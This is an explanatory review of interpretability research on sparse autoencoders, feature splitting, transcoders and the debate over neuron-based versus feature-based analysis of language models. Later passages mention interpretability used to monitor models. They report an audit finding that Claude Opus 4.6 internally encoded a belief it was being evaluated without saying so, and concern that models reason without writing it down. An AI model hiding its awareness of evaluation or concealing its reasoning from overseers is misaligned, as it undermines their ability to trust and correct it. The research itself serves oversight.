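In 2023, Bricken and colleagues studied a model with one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 neurons. They describe it as, in some sense, the simplest language model "we profoundly don't understand". It probably has fewer features than a larger model, and it was small enough for them to train on 100 billion tokens. Each feature's effect on the predicted token is close to linear, which makes the effect easy to calculate. They acknowledge that this near-linearity may make the results less likely to carry over to deeper models.

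Anthropic trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from the MLP layer. The dictionaries ranged from 512 units, or one per neuron, to 131,072 units, or 256 per neuron. Most of the published analysis covers a dictionary with 4,096 units. More training data made the learned features seem sharper and easier to interpret, though this was a subjective judgement.

The following year, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) settled the open question of whether the method would work on a commercial model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, they applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. This time they decomposed the residual stream halfway through the model instead of the neurons of an MLP layer, partly because the residual stream has fewer dimensions and so takes less compute to work with. They also expected to find abstract features there, and hoped to reduce the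 problem of features that are spread over several layers.

The three Sonnet dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million units. To choose the number of units and training steps for a given amount of computation, Templeton and colleagues trained many smaller autoencoders in which they varied both. The lowest loss fell roughly as a power of the computation used, and the best number of units grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps. They judged quality by the training loss because dictionaries with a low loss tended to have interpretable features, but they had "little confidence" that it was the best guide. In all three dictionaries, on average, fewer than 300 units were active per token.

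### Lost information and missing features

One way to find out how much a dictionary leaves out is to replace a layer's real activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and run the rest of the model. Bricken and colleagues compared the resulting loss $L_{\text{rec}}$ with the model's normal loss $L$ and with its loss $L_0$ when they set the whole MLP layer to zero:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{L_0 - L_{\text{rec}}}{L_0 - L}.$$

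The dictionary of 4,096 units recovered 79 per cent of the MLP layer's benefit, and the dictionary of 131,072 units recovered 94.5 per cent. Bricken and colleagues warn against reading too much into these figures. They expect a long tail of features, with each further percentage point requiring more units than the one before.

The comparison with a zeroed layer can also make an autoencoder look better than it is. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's loss is 2.0 normally, 7.0 with the layer zeroed, and 2.5 with the reconstruction. The share recovered is 90 per cent, but a rise from 2.0 to 2.5 may undo most of what the model gained from training. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of informal posts, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a model's residual stream typically made it perform like a model trained with less than a tenth,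 or even a hundredth, of the computation. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, replied that this seemed true but that the conversion into computation is hard to do well. The comparison should be most misleading in the residual stream, where zeroing removes everything the model has computed so far.

For Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues instead report that the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. Variance weights all differences between activation vectors equally, so this figure doesn't show how much the unexplained part affects the model's behaviour.

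Many units in the larger dictionaries were useless. Templeton and colleagues counted a unit as dead if it never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2 per cent of the units were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35 per cent in the middle one and 65 per cent in the largest. The largest dictionary was 32 times the size of the smallest but had only about 11 times as many working units, or about 12 million. The researchers expected better training to reduce the number of dead units.

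Even 12 million units did not cover all of Sonnet's knowledge. The model could list every London borough when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of them. A likely reason is that the training loss is an average over tokens, so a unit for a rare concept hardly lowers it. Sonnet may also have no separate feature for some boroughs and instead represent them by combining others, such as a feature for local government and one for a part of the city. In either case, the dictionary falls well short of the complete list of features that Elhage and colleagues wanted for safety.

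### Feature splitting

A larger dictionary adds features that a smaller one lacks. It also divides the smaller one's features into several, which Anthropic's researchers call feature splitting. In the one-layer model, the dictionary of 512 units had one feature for base64 text, the dictionary of 4,096 had three, and the dictionary of 16,384 had many more. Templeton and colleagues saw the same thing in Sonnet, where a single "San Francisco" feature in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

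The three base64 features puzzled Bricken and colleagues at first. One fires mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The digit feature makes the model less likely to predict another digit next, because two digits in a row normally form a single token, so the token after a digit rarely begins with another. The third feature had no obvious rule until they noticed that it responded strongly to a string that decodes to six spaces. It fires on base64 that encodes ordinary text. The researchers had not been looking for this distinction, and finding it shows the advantage of a method that does not need a list of concepts in advance.

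Splitting also helps explain some strange features in small dictionaries, such as one that fires on every word whose first token is the letter P. A model would gain little from devoting part of its MLP layer to such a feature. In larger dictionaries, it splits into many features that respond to P in different contexts. Features can also merge from one dictionary to the next, so the splits do not form a strict tree.

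Bricken and colleagues conjecture that a dictionary of unlimited size would recover an ideal set of features. Many of these features would cluster in similar directions, and a smaller dictionary would represent each cluster with one broad feature. If so, a small dictionary is a fair summary of a large one, and choosing the right size is less important.

The observations are equally consistent with splitting that continues for as long as researchers add units, without reaching a final set of features. The L1 penalty encourages some splitting. Suppose a model has one feature for base64 and one for digits, at right angles, and both are often active at a strength of 3. When both are active, two separate units incur a total penalty of 6λ, but a single unit for digits in base64 incurs only 4.24λ. If the autoencoder has spare units, training may add the combined unit even though the model uses only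 the two separate features.

There is some evidence that the finer features are more than a by-product of the penalty. The autoencoder is trained without the model's predictions, yet split features affect those predictions in different and sensible ways. One feature for the word "the" in mathematical prose makes "denominator" and "remainder" more likely to follow, while a narrower one for machine-learning texts makes "dataset" and "classifier" more likely. The distinction therefore matters to the model's output, but this does not show that the model has a separate feature for it, because a general "the" feature and a machine-learning feature could together produce the same effect. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether models are really composed of features or features are a convenient description.

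### Anthropic's use of the method since 2024

An autoencoder finds features at one point in a model but does not show how the model computes one feature from another. For its 2025 circuit-tracing work, Anthropic used a related tool called a cross-layer transcoder. An ordinary transcoder learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, again through a wide layer with few active units, so it imitates the layer's computation, while an autoencoder only re-describes its activity. In the cross-layer version, each unit reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Researchers can then graph which learned features influenced which others on a given prompt. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* largely followed Anthropic's procedure for both the transcoders and the graphs.

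Anthropic was still using sparse autoencoders in 2026, mainly to investigate particular incidents. According to the June issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), the team typically starts from a transcript in which a model did something worrying and looks for important features that were active, such as ones for distress or for awareness of being under evaluation. It can then monitor other transcripts for the same features. The work is unwieldy because an autoencoder treats each token separately, so even a short transcript can yield thousands or millions of feature activations, many of which concern syntax or the choice of a particular word.

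Kevin Der and colleagues in Anthropic's fellowship programme tried averaging the residual stream over a whole message before training the autoencoder. They tested this on the openly available model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. In one example, an assistant wrongly says that the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it is 95. An ordinary autoencoder's most active features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the averaged version's most active feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as judge, preferred the averaged features as a description of a message 77 per cent of the time. But when it had to pick the right message out of ten, it succeeded only 74 per cent of the time with averaged features, against 95 per cent with ordinary features, which often preserve exact words.

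Anthropic has also developed methods that don't use a dictionary. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that still compresses and rebuilds an activation vector, but uses text in place of the sparse units. One copy of the language model turns the vector into a written description, and another turns the description back into a vector. Anthropic used the method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model's activations encoded a belief that it was being evaluated, though its output did not mention this.

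In December 2026, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had "historically" focused mainly on trying to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. Over the previous year, the team had moved towards work that could help safety immediately or within six to 18 months. Among Lindsey's reasons were the need to find out why models have misbehaved and a concern that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The team had mainly used dictionary learning for decomposition, so the change implies less effort on complete dictionaries, though learned features could still be one of several tools for investigating what a model was doing when it went wrong.

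## Whether features describe a model better than neurons do

Training an autoencoder is worthwhile only if researchers learn something from its features that they could not learn from the neurons. A learned feature might copy a neuron that was already easy to interpret, or pick out a pattern in the text that the model never uses. Bricken and colleagues checked for both problems in their one-layer model, starting with a few features that they examined in detail.

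### The Arabic-script feature

One of these features responds to Arabic script, which is used to write Arabic, Persian and Urdu. The researchers chose features that a program can check, and a program can recognise Arabic characters far more easily than, say, text about fantasy games. The example therefore shows how good a learned feature can be, but not how good the average one is.

Arabic script makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises from 25 per cent when the feature is barely active to 98 per cent at activations above 5. In a random sample, the feature failed to fire on five instances of the Arabic prefix "al-" ("the"), though a second Arabic feature fired in exactly those places.

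To test whether the model uses the feature, the researchers subtracted it from the layer's activations and ran the rest of the model. In one short passage, the model became worse at predicting every token in Arabic script. When they gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the feature at its highest observed value, the model continued in Arabic script. The autoencoder was not trained on these effects, so they are good evidence that the model uses the feature in its computation.

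Anyone who examined the layer one neuron at a time would have missed the Arabic feature, because no single neuron does the same job. Among the 20 strongest examples for each of the 512 neurons, the researchers found just one passage in Arabic script. The feature's direction has weights of at least 0.1 in size on 27 neurons, and the three largest of these are negative. The neuron whose activity most closely matches the feature's responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic is only a small part of that mixture.

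Bricken and colleagues also trained a second model on the same data from a different random starting point. Its autoencoder found a very similar feature, whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with the first feature's, so the feature is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. But both models learned from the same text, so the match could reflect the text more than what the models learned to do with it.

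### Blind scores and a shuffled model

For a fairer sample, one of the authors, Adam Jermyn, scored randomly chosen features and neurons without knowing which were which. He looked at examples from the whole range of a unit's activations, because looking only at strong activations had misled the team in its work on SoLU. A high score required a confident, specific explanation that fitted both the examples and the tokens the unit made more likely. Jermyn scored 412 activation ranges from 162 features and neurons. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant he could not form any hypothesis.

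Using only one rater is a weakness, especially since he is an author. Blinding hid the labels from him, but the examples may have hinted at whether he was rating a feature or a neuron. Still, ordinary inconsistency in his judgements could hardly have produced such a large gap.

The researchers had also excluded 460 of the 4,096 features. Of these, 168 never fired in 100 million examples, and 292 fired on fewer than one in a million and were unusual in other ways. Even if all 460 had scored 0, the median for all 4,096 features would have been roughly the 44th percentile score of the remaining features, which is unlikely to be close to 0.

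Part of the gap in scores between features and neurons may come from the number of units, regardless of how well the autoencoder chose their directions. The dictionary had eight times as many features as the layer had neurons, so each feature could be more specific, and the scoring rewarded specificity.

Features also did better than neurons in two automated tests. In the first, Claude wrote an explanation of each unit and then used only that explanation to predict the unit's activations on new text. Its predictions were better for features. In the second, Claude used the explanation to judge whether the unit made a given token more likely. It was right 74 per cent of the time for features and 58 per cent for neurons, where guessing would give 50. The advantage is clear but smaller than Jermyn's scores suggest, and the explanations of neurons evidently contained some information.

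Interpretable features could still reflect patterns in the text alone rather than anything the model has learned. As a control, Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in the trained model, which kept the sizes of the weights but destroyed their arrangement. An autoencoder trained on the shuffled model still found many features for single tokens, such as "span" and "file". The researchers could make little sense of other features, which fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts such as code. A single-token feature is therefore weak evidence about what a model has learned, weaker than a feature for a broader context.

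*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a general problem. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to social situations in a dead salmon. Many interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives. The shuffled model is one such alternative, though the 2023 team compared it with the trained model mainly by reading the features.

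### Steering Claude 3 Sonnet

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues repeated the comparison with neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet. For 82 per cent of the features they sampled, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. In an automated test, 100 random features were more interpretable than 100 random neurons.

The first result shows that most features are not copies of single neurons, but it is weaker evidence against neurons than it seems, because the Sonnet features came from the residual stream. If several neurons in different earlier layers each contribute a little to a feature, none of them will match it closely, even if each is easy to understand.

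Neither result shows that the model uses the features. The best-known evidence that it does comes from steering, which means changing a model's internal activity to change its output. Templeton and colleagues found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and held it at ten times its usual maximum, and Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic also let the public try a model altered this way. *Popular Mechanistic Interpretability*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, presents that model as an intuitive illustration of what learned features can do.

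The effect fits the label so closely that it is unlikely to be a coincidence. But ordinary text never drives the feature to ten times its maximum, and a direction may have different effects at different strengths. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single direction that steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. He also trained two directions that each steer towards one task but together steer towards an unrelated one. Hewitt deliberately trained the directions to have these effects, so an autoencoder's features may have more predictable ones. Still, removing a feature at its normal strength, as Bricken and colleagues did with the Arabic feature, is a better test of what the model ordinarily uses it for.

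Steering does not favour features over neurons either. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, steered openly available models with the fixed direction that a neuron adds to the residual stream. This worked about as well as methods that require training.

### Tracing grammar through neurons

Researchers who trace circuits look for the parts of a model that produce a particular behaviour, and they had generally needed far fewer autoencoder features than neurons to explain it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that this difference came largely from how researchers had measured neurons.

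Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model from Meta. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do". Its preference, $m$, is the difference between the scores it gives the two verbs before it turns scores into probabilities. To test a circuit $C$, the researchers left its units alone and set all the other units of that kind to their average activations. They then calculated

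$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m(M)$ is the preference of the intact model and $m(\varnothing)$ the preference with every such unit at its average. A value of 1 means that the circuit fully preserves the model's preference. In the reverse test, they averaged only the circuit's units, which should remove the preference.

Arora and colleagues first changed where they measured neurons. An MLP layer multiplies its neurons' activations by a matrix of output weights, the down projection, and adds the result to the residual stream. Earlier comparisons had treated this matrix's outputs as neurons, but each output is a weighted sum of all the neurons in the layer. If one neuron tracked whether the subject was plural, the matrix would spread its activity over the whole output, and a circuit would need many outputs to capture what that neuron does.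 Arora and colleagues instead used the activations before the matrix, where the nonlinear function gives the layer a privileged basis. This made the circuits about 100 times smaller, though still somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder features.

The second change was a better way of choosing neurons. The usual method, integrated gradients, moves a neuron's activation in small steps from its value on a sentence with a singular subject to its value on the plural version, or the reverse. It measures how sensitive the verb preference is to the activation at each step, but the estimates can be noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues used a method called RelP, which needs only one calculation. It treats each nonlinear operation as multiplication by a constant. For example, Llama's neurons use the function $x \cdot \text{sigmoid}(x)$, and RelP holds the sigmoid at its current value. This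 makes the rest of the calculation linear, so the credit is easy to divide among neurons. RelP is an approximation, but the researchers used it only to select neurons and tested the resulting circuits in the original model.

With both changes, about 200 of the model's more than 450,000 MLP neurons gave near-perfect results, which was as few as with autoencoder features. This circuit accounts only for what differs between singular and plural, because setting the other neurons to their averages preserves whatever they do in the same way for all the test sentences. The sentences also follow just four simple patterns.

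Arora and colleagues then studied a task that Anthropic had examined with cross-layer transcoders, in which a model is given a city and must name the capital of its state. They found small sets of neurons for the step from the city to the state, and changing these neurons changed the answer. At least for this task, researchers did not need a learned dictionary to find an intermediate step in the model's reasoning.

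### Six neurons for the word after "an"

Arora and colleagues chose their tasks in advance, so they could have picked ones that suit neurons. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, instead searched for groups of neurons without specifying what the groups should do. Using the same model and ten million prompts, they identified the five neurons in each layer with the most influence on the next token. They linked neurons that appeared together unusually often, looked for clusters among the links and tested the clusters on another ten million prompts.

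One cluster, which includes six neurons, each in a different layer, helps the model to follow "an" with a word that begins with a vowel. Given "Diagnostic services play an", the model normally predicts "essential" with 75 per cent probability. When the researchers removed the cluster's neurons, the top prediction became "crucial", which cannot follow "an".

The researchers tested the six neurons on 8,000 prompts ending in "an", using KL divergence to measure how much the model's predictions changed (zero means no change). Removing the six neurons gave a median of 4.99, while removing six random ones usually changed almost nothing. In the reverse test, they kept the six, along with four neurons that are important on many kinds of prompt, and switched off the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers. This gave a median of only 0.053.

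The six neurons partly duplicate one another, so removing any one of them makes almost no difference. A researcher who tested them one at a time would conclude that none mattered, but the strongest one can produce most of the group's effect by itself. In another group, which copies words from earlier in the prompt, removing a single neuron badly disrupts the prediction.

The search found thousands of groups, but they cover a small part of what the model does. For 10.3 per cent of the test prompts, some group of up to 128 neurons could account for the contribution of at least one layer, compared with 3 per cent for random groups. When a single group had to account for at least 12 of the model's 32 layers, coverage fell to 3.3 per cent. Many of the groups also perform simple tasks, with an AI model classifying 42 per cent as completing common phrases and only 4 per cent as retrieving information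 or computing something.

Shilov and colleagues point out that their search could have missed many groups of neurons. For example, they looked only at the last token of each prompt, so they could not find neurons that work together across several positions. The true figure could therefore be higher than 10.3 per cent, but the remaining prompts are not evidence for neurons until someone finds the groups that explain them.

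### Polysemanticity without superposition

Cammarata goes further and argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for polysemantic neurons. He attributes most of the apparent mixing to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron responds to one pattern early in training and gradually comes to respond to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think these patterns were unrelated. If superposition had mixed them, the neuron would not have extended its response from one to the next in this way.

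Cammarata also withdraws the best early example of superposition, the InceptionV1 circuit of cars and dogs that he and Olah found in 2019. He now writes that no later neuron reads out the combination, and that he never saw another circuit like it. This weakens the original argument considerably, because storing a feature among other neurons is useful only if the network can recover it.

Cammarata's evidence from language models is more preliminary. In his audits of Qwen3-32B, he counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". He estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. These figures depend on what counts as one job. For instance, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He treats these as related, but a stricter judge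 could reasonably call the neuron mixed.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP neurons for each token. They grouped each neuron's strong activations by the other neurons that caused or used them, and found that most neurons had a single group or one that mattered far more than the rest. Given a short written description of a neuron, an AI judge could distinguish passages that activated it from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. They still found some genuinely polysemantic neurons.

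### How far the two sides conflict

The median score of 0 comes from a one-layer model with 512 neurons and the 90 per cent figure from a model with 32 billion parameters, so some of the gap may reflect a real difference between the models. The methods also differed. Jermyn gave weak activations as much attention as strong ones, while Cammarata and Tigges's team concentrated on strong ones.

Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations on each token, in the parts of the model that vary from token to token, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. But the remaining neurons can still be numerous. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous post (inneratom-ai, 2026), applied the same limit on the increase in loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to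 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the largest needed about 20 times as many neurons. If that pattern continues, researchers who study neurons will have more of them to examine on each token as models grow.

The circuit results conflict less with Anthropic's findings. If one of the 200 agreement neurons also responded to chemical formulas, it would look like a neuron that responds only to plurals, because the test sentences contain no formulas. Finding a small circuit for one task therefore does not show that its neurons are monosemantic. Six neurons that matter mainly as a group even fit quite well with the idea that a feature is a direction involving several neurons.

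Neurons can still be useful for tracing a computation even when the features are clean. A list of active features may explain what an MLP layer contributed to the output without explaining how its neurons produced that contribution. Arora and colleagues also prefer neurons because they are the model's own parts and using them leaves no reconstruction error to interpret.

Both sides may also be right about different parts of a transformer. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among MLP neurons, because the stream needs more compression and superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If so, autoencoders would be most useful on the residual stream, where Anthropic applied them in Sonnet. The Arabic feature comes from an MLP layer, but it is consistent with this view,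 because a feature can spread over 27 neurons even if the layer has no more features than neurons.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, is the closest thing to a reply from the company, and it mostly favours neurons. Shone and Dunlap judge a neuron by what it adds to the model's output as well as by what makes it fire. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. These triggers look unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the token "John" more likely. By this standard, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases sampled. This doesn't show that each neuron has one meaning, because a neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions.

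Shone and Dunlap found that, for safety work, neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Lindsey announced a change of priorities ten days later, but this was not the same as deciding that neurons were the right unit.
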